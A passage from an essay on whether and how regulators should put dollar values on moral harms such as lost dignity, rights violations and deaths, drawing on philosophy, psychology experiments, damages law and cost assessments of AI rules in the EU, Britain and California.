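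British officials can use a standard Home Office list of the costs of crimes, which values a victim's suffering as a loss of healthy life. The 2018 edition puts the cost of a rape at £39,360, which was less than $60,000 at the time and under a fifth of the American survey figure. The British method counts a wrong only to the extent that it makes the victim ill, whereas Cohen's respondents could also have been paying to live in a safer and more decent place. The lower figure therefore doesn't imply that rape is a lesser wrong in Britain.

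### Whose preferences should count?

Posner and Sunstein think agencies should price moral concerns more often. If John suffers when dolphins suffer, then protecting dolphins makes John better off, and the amount he would pay to protect them is the best available measure of how much. They concede that John's welfare isn't the main reason to protect dolphins, and that the amount he would pay doesn't measure what the dolphins gain. But an agency that ignores John's loss treats it as zero, which they think may be unlawful.

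Their strongest argument is about how strict a rule should be. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose their use of minerals that finance mass atrocities, and by their account the rule cost industry about $5 billion. They ask whether the commission should have adopted a slightly more effective version that cost $50 billion, a question that someone who refuses to price moral gains still has to answer.

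Some people would also pay to have others discriminated against. Suppose a landlord's software rejects 1,000 qualified tenants because of their ethnicity, and each would pay $200 to be treated fairly, for a total of $200,000. If 50,000 neighbours would each pay $10 to keep them out, their total is $500,000, and the discrimination passes a cost-benefit test. Posner and Sunstein accept that the law puts some preferences off-limits, so an agency could exclude the neighbours' $500,000. But it would still value each tenant's right at only $200, and at less if the tenants were poorer.

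Acland (2021), in *What's in, what's out?*, proposes that cost-benefit analysis include only effects for which consumer sovereignty should govern, meaning that people's own preferences should have the final say. Economists usually define the analysis more broadly, to include anything people would pay for, and people would certainly pay for rights. Under Acland's proposal, preferences should settle a city's choice between a quieter road and a faster one, but not its decision about whether members of an ethnic minority may rent a flat, so that decision belongs outside the calculation.

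Acland also argues that wrongly including an effect does more damage than wrongly leaving one out. This is plausible when officials look beyond the total, since they can still weigh a right that the analyst has only described. It is less convincing when they look only at the total, as with the deaths that EPA described in its turbine rule but left out of the sum. An agency also can't use the boundary to decide how much to spend on a right it has left out of the calculation.

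### Describing dignity instead of pricing it

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (2014), Rachel Bayefsky proposed that agencies put costs in dollars, leave dignity unpriced, and weigh the two. Agencies would have to describe the harm to dignity in detail, including what happens to people and how serious it is in that setting. She calls this qualitative specificity. The Justice Department's explanation of why a wheelchair user needs to reach a toilet from the side is a fair example.

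She gives three reasons against pricing dignity. First, dignity comes mixed with other goods. Even if researchers found that people would pay more than 5 cents for an accessible toilet, they wouldn't know how much of that was for dignity and how much for safety. Second, any price, however high, gives dignity the wrong kind of value, because part of valuing some things properly is not thinking of them in terms of money. Third, agencies may be tempted to reuse a price from one setting in another. An official assessing a rule on AI-generated sexual images might borrow the $600 figure for unwanted touching in prison, although the two wrongs have little in common.

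Bayefsky distinguishes weighing something against money from finding its equivalent in money. She uses this distinction to answer the objection that an agency which accepts a $19 million cost for the sake of dignity has priced dignity at $19 million or more. The price of a coat fully compensates the shop that sells it, but when an agency decides that an accessible toilet costs too much, the people who go without it have still lost something, which she calls a moral remainder. An agency that had assigned dignity a value of $2.20 a visit could regard the matter as settled despite this loss.

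Eric Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, suspects that agencies can price dignity at least sometimes. He worries more about what they could do with it unpriced. Pollution puts people in hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures, so an agency could invoke dignity to justify almost any clean air rule. Bayefsky's own examples include an EPA analysis that mentions the loss of dignity in a slow death. (An appeal to unpriced liberty can justify almost any repeal in the same way.)

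Bayefsky replies to this kind of criticism that her method is as definite as the subject allows. That is true, but it won't restrain an agency that has already made up its mind. Publishing the net cost of the protection would help more. In the toilet analysis, officials subtracted the benefits they could price and found that the extra space costs just under 5 cents a visit where the door swings out and about $2.20 where it swings in. An agency can publish this net cost alongside a description of the humiliation the space prevents, without putting a dollar value on dignity.

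### What courts award

Courts often award money for violations of rights, which seems to show that such wrongs can be priced. U.S. federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year that an innocent person spends in federal prison, or $100,000 a year after a death sentence. Juries can award much more. In 2024 a federal jury in Chicago awarded $50 million to Marcel Brown, who had spent nearly ten years in prison on a wrongful conviction, which is about $5 million a year, or a hundred times the ordinary federal limit. In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 because a European Commission website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States.

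These sums differ from prices because a price is what someone would agree to beforehand, when they could still refuse. Nobody offered Brown $5 million a year to go to prison and let him decline. An employer also can't buy the right to discriminate by paying damages in advance, because a court can order it to stop. Courts award money afterwards because it is the best substitute they have for the lost years or the job offer, which they can't give back.

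The Department of Justice used jury awards to estimate what a victim of prison rape would be "willing to accept", but jurors chose those amounts after the assaults, and no victim had agreed to them beforehand. Cohen, whom the department quotes in a footnote, considers jury awards "not entirely appropriate for use in cost-benefit analysis" because an analyst needs to know what people would pay in advance. Bayefsky adds that damages are also meant to deter future offenders, so an award may reflect more than the victim's loss.

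The US Supreme Court has refused to let juries put a dollar value on a constitutional right in itself. *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Damages*, concerned a Michigan teacher whose school board suspended him after parents complained about his lessons on human reproduction. The trial judge told jurors they could award damages for the importance of the rights the board had violated. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that damages must compensate for actual injuries, such as lost pay and distress, and not reflect a jury's view of what a right is worth. In an earlier case about pupils suspended without a hearing, the Court held that a plaintiff who proves a violation but no injury can recover at most one dollar.

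Legislatures sometimes set a sum in advance, but they have aims other than measuring the wrong done. Under an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans, a company that collects them without consent owes $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it might owe 9,500 of them more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The next year the legislature limited the law to one payment per person, which would have capped the total at $47.5 million for the same loss of privacy.

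Limits on damages for discrimination are just as arbitrary. In sex discrimination cases, federal law caps combined awards for distress and punishment at $50,000 per person if the employer has up to 100 workers and $300,000 if it has more than 500. Congress set these caps in 1991 and has never raised them. If hiring software rejected 4,000 women because of their sex, an analyst who used the caps as prices would value the harm at $200 million or $1.2 billion, depending only on the size of the firms that used it.

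## Does putting a price on a grave harm wrong anyone?

An agency can usually find a dollar figure for a wrong, even if it has to borrow one from a survey or a damages cap. Many philosophers and lawyers think it shouldn't use one, however good the figure is. People often conflate their objections in public debate, but each has its own premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Friends, lives and dollars

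One objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale:

1. Cost-benefit analysis needs a common scale for everything it compares.
2. Some values, such as human life and equal treatment, share no scale with money.
3. Without a common scale, nobody can compare two things.
4. So an analyst who prices a life or a civil right reports a comparison that doesn't exist.

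Sunstein supported the second premise in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), where he argued that people don't assess human goods along a single metric. In 2017, he and Eric Posner urged agencies to price moral commitments. The two positions are compatible if the price measures only the loss a wrong causes to the people who care about it, which is how Posner and Sunstein describe it.

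The philosopher Joseph Raz went further and argued that some things can't be compared with money. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) examines his argument using the example of a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who will drop a close friend. Most people would refuse and feel insulted. Raz asks what belief could explain this. He argues that they can't think the friendship is worth less than the money, or the same. They can't think it is worth more either, because then they would happily buy a friend for a million dollars. That leaves only the belief that friendship and money are incomparable, and Raz concludes that anyone without this belief is incapable of friendship.

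Chang finds this hard to believe. A person can surely think a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. And people who had never considered whether friendship can be compared with money would not lose all their friends by deciding that it can. She suggests that Raz has mistaken the judgment that friendship is worth far more than money for the judgment that the two can't be compared.

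Even if Raz is right about friends, his argument covers only direct exchanges. As Chang explains, most people would refuse cash to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. They would refuse a lump sum to breathe a carcinogen, but many accept a better-paid job that exposes them to it. A safety rule is more like the rescue, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated largely from jobs that carry such risks.

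The third premise is the weakest. In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection, Chang distinguishes incommensurable things, which nobody can measure precisely on one scale, from incomparable things, which nobody can rank. One option can be morally better than another without being better by "2.34 units". An official can therefore decide that a rule is worth its cost without a common scale.

This helps the official more than the analyst, who has to add effects together and can't add rankings. But rankings do limit the possible price. Suppose officials would readily spend $2 million to prevent one expected death and would refuse to spend $200 million. At $20 million, they judge neither spending nor refusing to be better. If the two were exactly equal, spending would be better at $19.9 million, but the officials still can't say that it is. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.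 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some of them explain such cases by vagueness in the word "better", some by our ignorance, and Chang by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

Whichever explanation is right, the analyst should use a price range for this kind of incommensurability instead of a single number. If officials hesitate at every cost between $10 million and $30 million for preventing a death, the analyst can use that range. A rule that costs $1 million per death prevented is worth it at any price in the range.

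Chang also points out that every comparison is made in some respect. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, but they aren't simply better. In the same way, an analyst can use dollar values to compare two policies' effects on people's welfare without comparing how just the policies are. The objection therefore succeeds against an analyst who presents the total as a measure of everything that matters.

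### Treating people as goods

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher whose arguments Chang disputes, holds that people value different things in different ways. They use a tool, love a child and respect a stranger, and pricing suits only the things they use. This suggests an objection to pricing as an act, whatever decision it leads to:

1. Officials express an attitude towards people by the way they reason about them.
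2. When they put a price on a life or a right, they treat it as something for sale.
3. This is disrespectful, and it also leads people to value the life or right less.
4. So pricing wrongs people even when it leads to a good decision.

The first premise is true. If a mayor repairs a dangerous bridge only because the people who cross it vote for the mayor's party, the mayor has made a good decision but still insulted everyone else.

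The other two premises owe much to Kelman's essay *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), which drew a record number of replies in the magazine *Regulation*. Kelman compares pricing to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Praise is worth little to someone who has paid for it. He argues that declaring something not for sale settles its special status for good, while pricing it encourages people to keep reconsidering that status. If someone regularly asked citizens how much they would take for their vote, some would eventually start to wonder. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling make a similar charge in *Priceless* (2004). *Well-Being Analysis vs. Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes their view that pricing "trivializes the very values that gave rise to those policies in the first place".

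But Kelman's examples mostly involve buying and selling, and an agency that values a reduction in risk isn't offering anyone's life for sale. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong replies to Kelman that he himself may specially value a family relationship and still phone less often when long-distance rates are high. He can respond to the price of a call without treating his relatives as things to be bought and sold.

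Officials have worried about how their figures sound. In a 1993 memorandum, the US Department of Transportation told staff not to write that the department had "set the value of life at $2.5 million", but to write that research indicated this was a reasonable estimate of what people would pay for safety. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, cites the memorandum as evidence of how carefully officials separate statistical lives from real ones. The preferred wording is more accurate as well as softer.

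There is little evidence that pricing has made officials value lives less, and Kelman offers anecdotes but no measurements. The department's figure has risen from $2.5 million to $14.2 million, or roughly 2.5 times after adjusting for inflation. One wouldn't expect that rise if Kelman were right, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because better studies and higher incomes could explain it.

Whether a price is disrespectful seems to depend on its purpose. Radin (1993) observes that paying a victim can treat the harm and the money as equivalent, or it can compensate the victim without claiming that they are. A similar distinction applies to regulation. Workers have little reason to feel insulted when an agency uses a VSL to show that their employer should spend more on their safety. They would have good reason if the agency wrote that their right to equal treatment was worth $200 per worker and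 that their employer could therefore keep violating it.

### The hospital director's dilemma

In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock explain that people find it offensive, and not just difficult, when researchers ask them what a child or a friendship is worth in dollars. They call such comparisons taboo trade-offs.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) report two experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In the first, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected 90 with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine that the law forbids or restricts, including votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. Their outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the others.

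The researchers also asked the students to volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half were asked before they saw the list of purchases and half after. Among liberals, willingness to help averaged 4.4 for those asked before and 5.7 for those asked after, and conservatives showed a similar difference. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, because just thinking about the forbidden trades seemed to make people want to reaffirm their values.

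In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who can save a five-year-old called Johnny with a liver transplant. In half of the versions, the transplant would use up $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, there is only one liver and another boy needs it just as badly. Robert either decides quickly or agonizes over the choice. The table shows how outraged people were, on average, on the same scale:

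| Robert's choice | Decides quickly | Decides after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.4 | 3.2 |

People think worse of Robert for taking his time when he weighs a life against money, even if he makes the choice they prefer. Outrage averaged 1.5 when he saved Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he saved him after long thought. When he weighs one life against another, people think better of him for taking his time.

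These experiments can't show whether the anger was justified. The libertarians were scarcely annoyed by the trades that upset everyone else, while the socialists also objected to some of the ordinary ones. A strong reaction therefore isn't enough to show that a trade is wrong. The disagreement between the groups doesn't prove there is no right answer, though, since people have disagreed about slavery too.

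The hospital story also omits the other children whom a million dollars' worth of equipment and doctors would probably save. If Robert had explained that the money would save three other children, many readers might have agreed with him. Solow, an economist who also replied to Kelman, makes the general point that in a choice between hospital beds and preventive treatment "lives are traded against lives", with dollars as the unit of measurement. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or as a tragic choice between lives. Those people may have learned a relevant fact, or may just be easy to persuade.

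Johnny also has a name and an age, unlike the people in a regulatory impact analysis, so the experiment is better evidence about rescuing an identified person than about small risks spread over millions of people. It still suggests that an official who agonizes openly over the price of a life will anger people, which gives officials a reason to do the calculation quietly or not at all.

### Rights against the total

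Kelman and Heinzerling also argue that some harms are forbidden however much other people gain from them:

1. People have a right that others not kill them, or deny them a job because of their race.
2. Nobody may violate a right just because the gains would be larger than the losses.
3. Cost-benefit analysis permits a harm whenever the gains are larger.
4. The people at risk haven't agreed to it.
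5. So officials who decide by the total wrong those people.

For the second premise, Kelman imagines a police chief who can't catch a gang of thieves. He frames an innocent man, the thefts fall, and nobody ever finds out. Even if the people spared from theft would have suffered more than the prisoner does, most people think the chief did something terrible. Measuring the suffering in days instead of dollars would make no difference. Chen's *What's in a Number* treats both monetization and aggregation as central to cost-benefit analysis, and this objection applies to aggregation.

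Solow answers that no textbook version of the method would justify framing the innocent. In the textbooks, some ethical and political principles override the total. He therefore concedes the second premise and rejects the third, at least as a description of how officials should use the analysis. Officials must still decide which principles override the total, and in which cases.

Heinzerling thinks regulators ignore an obvious resemblance between killing someone and continuing a deadly activity. The law doesn't let one person kill another just because he would pay $10 million for the death and the official value of a life is lower. Yet many people think a company should be free to continue a deadly activity if stopping would cost more than the dollar value of the lives saved. She argues that calling these lives "statistical" hides the resemblance, because it suggests that nobody in particular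 will die.

She shows that people's concern for victims doesn't depend on knowing their names. When someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, the response was enormous even though nobody knew who would swallow the next one. After the 1999 earthquake in Turkey, rescuers crossed the world to search for strangers. Yet people in large cities walk past homeless people whose faces they can see. She is right. Statistical deaths happen to real people, and not knowing in advance who will die doesn't make those deaths less bad.

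The comparison with a paid killing is less convincing. The killer aims at a particular death and makes it close to certain. A bus company knows that its buses will hit someone eventually, but few people think that running them with reasonable care violates a pedestrian's rights. How much care is reasonable depends partly on what it costs. DeLong objects on similar grounds to the slogan that workers have a right to a safe workplace, since safety is a matter of degree. He imagines cleaning a city's air so that asthmatics don't have to move away. It matters morally whether this spares one asthmatic from moving but eliminates 1,000 jobs, or spares 1,000 asthmatics but eliminates one job, yet the right to clean air is the same in both cases.

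Heinzerling also argues that analysts claim to price only risk but treat the result as the price of a life. They add nothing for the resulting deaths, and they discount according to when a person is likely to die rather than when the exposure occurs. At a 7 percent discount rate, a death valued at $10 million counts for only $2.6 million if it comes twenty years after the exposure. Neither practice quite proves her point. People pay to reduce a risk because they don't want to die, so adding a second sum for the death would count much of the loss twice. They may also pay less today to avoid a cancer that would kill them in twenty years than to avoid a crash tomorrow, and an analyst who discounts for that reason is still pricing risk.

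The premise about consent raises a different problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has in some sense agreed to the risk, though Kelman doubts how free the choice is. Agencies apply the value derived from those wages to people who live downwind of a factory and never agreed to the risk. But requiring actual consent from everyone exposed to a risk would let any resident veto any road or power station. Officials can instead ask whether each person would have reason to accept the arrangement as a whole. For roads the answer is probably yes, because nearly everyone who bears the risk also uses them. It is much harder to say yes when one group bears the risk and another takes the profit.

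### Is an implied price an endorsed one?

Defenders of pricing often reply that nobody can avoid it. In Kelman's account of their argument, officials who issue a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion are "in effect" valuing a life at $10 million or more. On this view, an agency that refuses to price lives still does so, but without examining the price it sets.

The arithmetic is right, but Kelman denies that officials who never chose the figure have reasoned with it. Officials who use a price choose it first and then calculate the answer. If they deliberate without one, they may learn the implied figure only when an economist works it out afterwards, so it describes their decision but didn't cause it.

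An implied price is also less definite than an official one. The decision to spend $1 billion shows only that the officials valued each life at at least $10 million. If they later reject a rule that would save 100 lives for $3 billion, that suggests an upper limit of $30 million. Even these limits assume that the officials cared only about lives and costs. They may have issued the first rule partly because the victims were children, or because the company had lied about the danger.

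More important, an agency that officially adopts a price commits itself to future trades at that price. If it adopts $10 million per death, it has a reason to let a company make a change that earns $11 million and causes one more expected death. Officials who have only issued the $1 billion rule have made no such commitment. They might think the rule was worth its cost and still reject the company's proposal, because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

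Implied prices are still useful for finding waste. Suppose one rule costs $100 million and prevents five deaths, while another would cost the same and prevent fifty. If the agency can afford only one, choosing the first leaves 45 more people dead. The economists Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito argued in their reply to Kelman that avoiding such calculations can "sacrifice lives needlessly". They are right, although the agency can compare these two rules by their cost per death prevented, without putting a dollar value on each death. It needs that value to decide whether either rule is worth $100 million.

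An official who leaves a risk in place hasn't necessarily endorsed the price that decision implies for the lives lost. But once someone has pointed out that price, the official can't keep making the same decision and claim not to know. DeLong says that to govern is to choose, and that a policy of "happy ignorance" betrays the people officials serve. That seems fair, at least for officials who could easily have found out the price.

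### Whose money counts

The last objection is about fairness:

1. Richer people can pay more to avoid the same harm.
2. So an analyst who adds up willingness to pay counts a harm for less when it falls on poor people.
3. Those who gain from a policy are often not the ones it harms, and they rarely compensate them.
4. So the total can favor making poor people suffer for the benefit of rich people.

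The first premise is true. The second doesn't apply to deaths within the United States, since agencies there use one value for everybody, but this departs from the method's own logic. In a footnote to *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Who's Your Daddy?*, Sunstein accepts that there is a good argument "within the terms of cost-benefit analysis itself" for values that vary from person to person. Heinzerling quotes Viscusi arguing in 1994 that the Department of Transportation should put a higher value on the lives of airline passengers than on those of people killed in cars, because the passengers have higher incomes. The single value also covers only deaths, so privacy, comfort and freedom from insult still count for more when the person who would pay to protect them is rich.

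Analysts can correct for differences in ability to pay with income weights, as the 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed. Suppose 1,000 people use an identification app, each with an income of $100,000 and each willing to pay $250 for it. The app exposes the identities of 1,000 others, who earn $25,000 each and would each pay $100 to avoid this. Without weights, the gains are $250,000 and the losses $100,000, so the app passes a cost-benefit test. If a dollar's weight is inversely proportional to income and equals 1 at $50,000, the gains fall to $125,000 and the losses rise to $200,000, so the app fails.

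Weighting addresses the second premise but not the third. The exposed people still lose, and if the app were somewhat more popular, even the weighted total would be positive despite their loss. The law professor Waisman argues that an analysis based on the VSL doesn't adequately account for how risks, costs and benefits fall on different groups. In such an analysis, ten deaths in one poor neighborhood add up to the same figure as ten spread across a state.

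In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the best-known defense of the method, Adler and Posner (1999) accept much of this. They agree that a positive total doesn't by itself make a policy right, and they even reject the Kaldor–Hicks principle, the usual economic defense of the method. They treat cost-benefit analysis as a procedure for finding out roughly which policies make people better off overall. Like a medical test, it is worth using if the harm from its errors plus the expense of using it is smaller than for the alternatives. They think it usually is, provided agencies adjust for large differences in wealth and for preferences that are ill-informed or don't serve people's own welfare.

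In a piece for the D.C. Bar, Adler admits that some people will die young because of policies the method approves. He argues that a government can't limit itself to policies that help everybody, and that a large enough gain to others can justify the loss. A critic who believes in rights will reply that this is what's in dispute. Adler and Posner say, however, that their version of the method is consistent with treating rights and fair distribution as separate considerations, which officials can give whatever weight they deserve.

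Adler and Posner's argument is a good defense of the method as one source of information. Many supporters of pricing would like a stronger defense, because Adler and Posner give up the claim that the total should determine the decision. An agency that treats the total as final can't rely on their argument, and the objections about rights and fairness apply in full.

### When every option is wrong

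The philosopher Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Adding up costs and benefits can help answer the obvious question, but a policy with net benefits of $1 billion may still involve a serious wrong, and so may every alternative.

Nussbaum argues that the tragic question has practical value even if the answer to the obvious one stays the same, because people who recognize that they face only bad options are more likely to ask how to change society so that others don't face the same choice. Robert can give the single liver to only one boy, and no amount of money would change that. But someone who sees the choice as tragic may start recruiting organ donors instead of concluding that the hospital has done its best.

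Officials can abuse this idea. People more readily accept a trade-off when someone calls it tragic, so an official can use the word to win approval for an ordinary one. One way to detect this is to check whether the official later does anything to help the people who lost out or to prevent a repeat.

### Biased software and an engineered epidemic

Suppose hiring software rejects 4,000 applicants because of their race, and replacing it would cost the employers $10 million, or $2,500 per applicant. If an analyst valued each wrong at $2,000, the analysis would favor keeping the software. The objection from rights is strongest here, because the law already forbids employers to buy their way out of equal treatment, and they can stop using the software without wronging anyone. Weighting by income might raise the value of each wrong above $2,500 and reverse the result, but the applicants' claim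 shouldn't depend on that.

Even so, the right not to be discriminated against doesn't determine how much to spend looking for hidden bias. Suppose a first $1 million of auditing would protect 400 applicants, a second million 40 more, and a third only four. The cost per additional applicant protected rises from $2,500 to $25,000 and then to $250,000. An agency has to stop spending at some point, and it could use these figures to decide when without suggesting that anyone may pay for permission to discriminate.

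The right is much harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Suppose releasing a new AI model gives each of 340 million Americans an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying in an engineered epidemic. That is 340 expected deaths, and nobody asked the people at risk. But a right against every such risk would forbid almost any capable model, including one that could help design vaccines. Anyone who relies on rights has to say how large a chance is too large, and the idea of a right doesn't supply that number.

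Pricing also seems less insulting in this case, because the agency would be using the price to argue for protecting people, who might reasonably be more offended if the total left out their deaths. Incommensurability matters less too, because a price range of $10 million to $30 million per death changes the result threefold, while experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by far more.

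The complaint about fairness still applies in a different form, because the developer's shareholders and customers would receive much of the gain while people who had never used the model would share the risk. In the worst case, extinction, the winners couldn't compensate the losers even in theory, because nobody would be left.

The epidemic is also more likely than the other case to be tragic in Nussbaum's sense. Releasing the model puts people at risk without their consent, but holding it back may let patients die whom it would have helped to cure. A government that took her question seriously would try to reduce this conflict, for instance by funding enough laboratories and skilled testers to finish the safety tests in days instead of months.

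## How have the harms been counted in analyses of AI rules so far?

Governments have rarely tried to put a monetary value on AI's harms, so they have seldom had to answer these objections. In most analyses of actual AI rules, officials estimate companies' compliance costs in money but describe in words the harms the rules would protect people from.

### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Apart from a few bans, its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Before proposing the law in April 2021, the European Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to duties for every AI system. It chose duties for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

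The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The Commission worked out a total for the whole EU in four steps:

1. Preparing data, keeping records and informing users costs up to €10,780 per system.
2. Developers would do about a third of this work anyway. That leaves €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent of the €170,000 that an average system costs to develop.
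3. The Commission called this 4 to 5 percent and applied it to the highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, which gave about €3 billion.
4. It expected 5 to 15 percent of systems to be high-risk, so it put the total at €100 million to €500 million a year.

Outside checks would add about €100 million. The total excludes the €5,000 to €8,000 a year that companies using the systems would pay for human oversight where they needed it.

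The Commission gave no figure for the deaths, injuries or discrimination that the law would prevent. It did cite an estimate that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €295 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national ones. The Commission also wrote that if recruitment software could make money only by being allowed to discriminate against women, the women's right would prevail over the lost business. Officials who take this view can leave discrimination without a monetary value, but they still need some idea of how much of it the law would prevent, which the Commission didn't estimate.

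Almost all the public argument was about the costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put them at €31 billion over five years and warned that a small business might pay €400,000 for a single high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the critics had misread its figures. It had estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, and its later products would cost less. The correction is fair, but for such a company even the lower figure of €193,000 is about thirty times the Commission's figure for the cost per system, and more than the €174,000 in value that an average small or medium-sized EU company adds in a year.

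The Commission defended its low figure by arguing that companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them. According to Tech Monitor, the critics' spokesman, Mueller, replied that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. The Commission answered that people's rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies". But Mueller had a point, because if companies would do a third of the work without the law, preventing the harm that this third prevents isn't a benefit of the law. An analyst who subtracts such work from the costs has to subtract its effects from the benefits too, which is hard when the benefits haven't been quantified.

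The Commission's assessment also doesn't cover the part of the AI Act that matters most for catastrophes, the chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Council and the Parliament added that chapter after the Commission made its proposal.

### Delaying the AI Act

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission promised that the package would cut businesses' administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029.

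The AI changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Nearly all of the savings come from two changes. Companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understand AI, which would save up to €223 million. The delay would save €68 million to €204 million, because technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready and complying without them would cost an estimated 34 percent more.

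The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had joined a voluntary scheme to prepare for the AI Act. Of these companies, 20 percent expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent by 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent by 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The Commission could have reached its average only by counting those companies as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57 percent and the saving is €113 million to €340 million. The percentages are also consistent with as few as fifteen responses, and the companies had an interest in a delay.

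The Commission accepted that postponing the duties could delay the protection of fundamental rights. It weighed this against the risk that companies would find the rules unworkable or extremely expensive, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". It had used a handful of survey answers to produce a figure of €204 million, but it didn't estimate how many people would go unprotected during the delay or put a euro value on the harm to them.

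A break-even calculation would have been easy. Suppose it is worth €10,000 to spare someone from being wrongly refused a job, a loan or a benefit. The break-even point is then between 6,800 and 20,400 more people wrongly refused each year because of the delay. Beyond that point, the delay does more harm than good. The higher number is about one EU resident in 22,000. Nobody knows whether the delay will do that much harm, and rules without standards might have prevented little, but the calculation would have given readers a number to debate.

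The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the Commission for calculating savings and calling the result a cost-benefit analysis. One change it discusses would end the duty to register systems that their developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. This would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU. Regulators would then have to find these systems another way, which could easily cost more. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should weigh estimated savings against any benefits that a change would remove.

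The EU adopted the changes in mid-2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide last updated in October 2026, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission was right that the standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. The final text also restricts intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The Commission's analysis had not covered those restrictions.

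Critics who want fewer rules are dissatisfied too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, warns that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up.

The EU passed the law even though the benefit figures were missing. But when the Commission wanted to postpone the law, it could announce a saving without giving a figure for the harm to be weighed against it, as EPA did with its turbine rule.

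### Britain and California

The British government commissioned Frontier Economics to compare two ways of regulating AI, creating a central regulator or giving existing regulators stronger powers, with doing nothing new. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023) models how each would affect the AI market through bans, compliance costs, customers' trust and investors' uncertainty. It also covers the cost to the government and to companies that build AI for their own use. In the model, banning products had the largest effect on the market.

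Frontier Economics thought it was not yet possible to quantify the benefit of preventing harm, and discussed discrimination and social manipulation in words. It warned that readers would be tempted to look only at the numbers. Existential risk appears in a footnote about a 2017 remark by Elon Musk.

The economists put numbers only on benefits that reach the industry. Their model includes the extra sales when regulation makes customers trust AI and buy more of it. But if regulation stops a system from giving women lower credit scores, the model counts the women's gain only if it also shows up as sales.

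California put a dollar value on a harm, losses from cybercrime, when it assessed the rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits that its privacy agency adopted in 2025. The assessment estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year and reduce losses from cybercrime by $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits.

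There was good reason to doubt the estimated benefits, which would have to grow by more than 50 percent a year for nine years. They also came from better security, not from the rules on automated decisions. The agency said those rules would improve privacy and fairness but put no dollar value on the gains. It later narrowed the rules to cover about a tenth as many businesses, and their estimated first-year cost fell from $834 million to $143 million. Because nobody had put a dollar value on the protection consumers lost, the change appeared to save $691 million with no offsetting loss.

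### US federal rules

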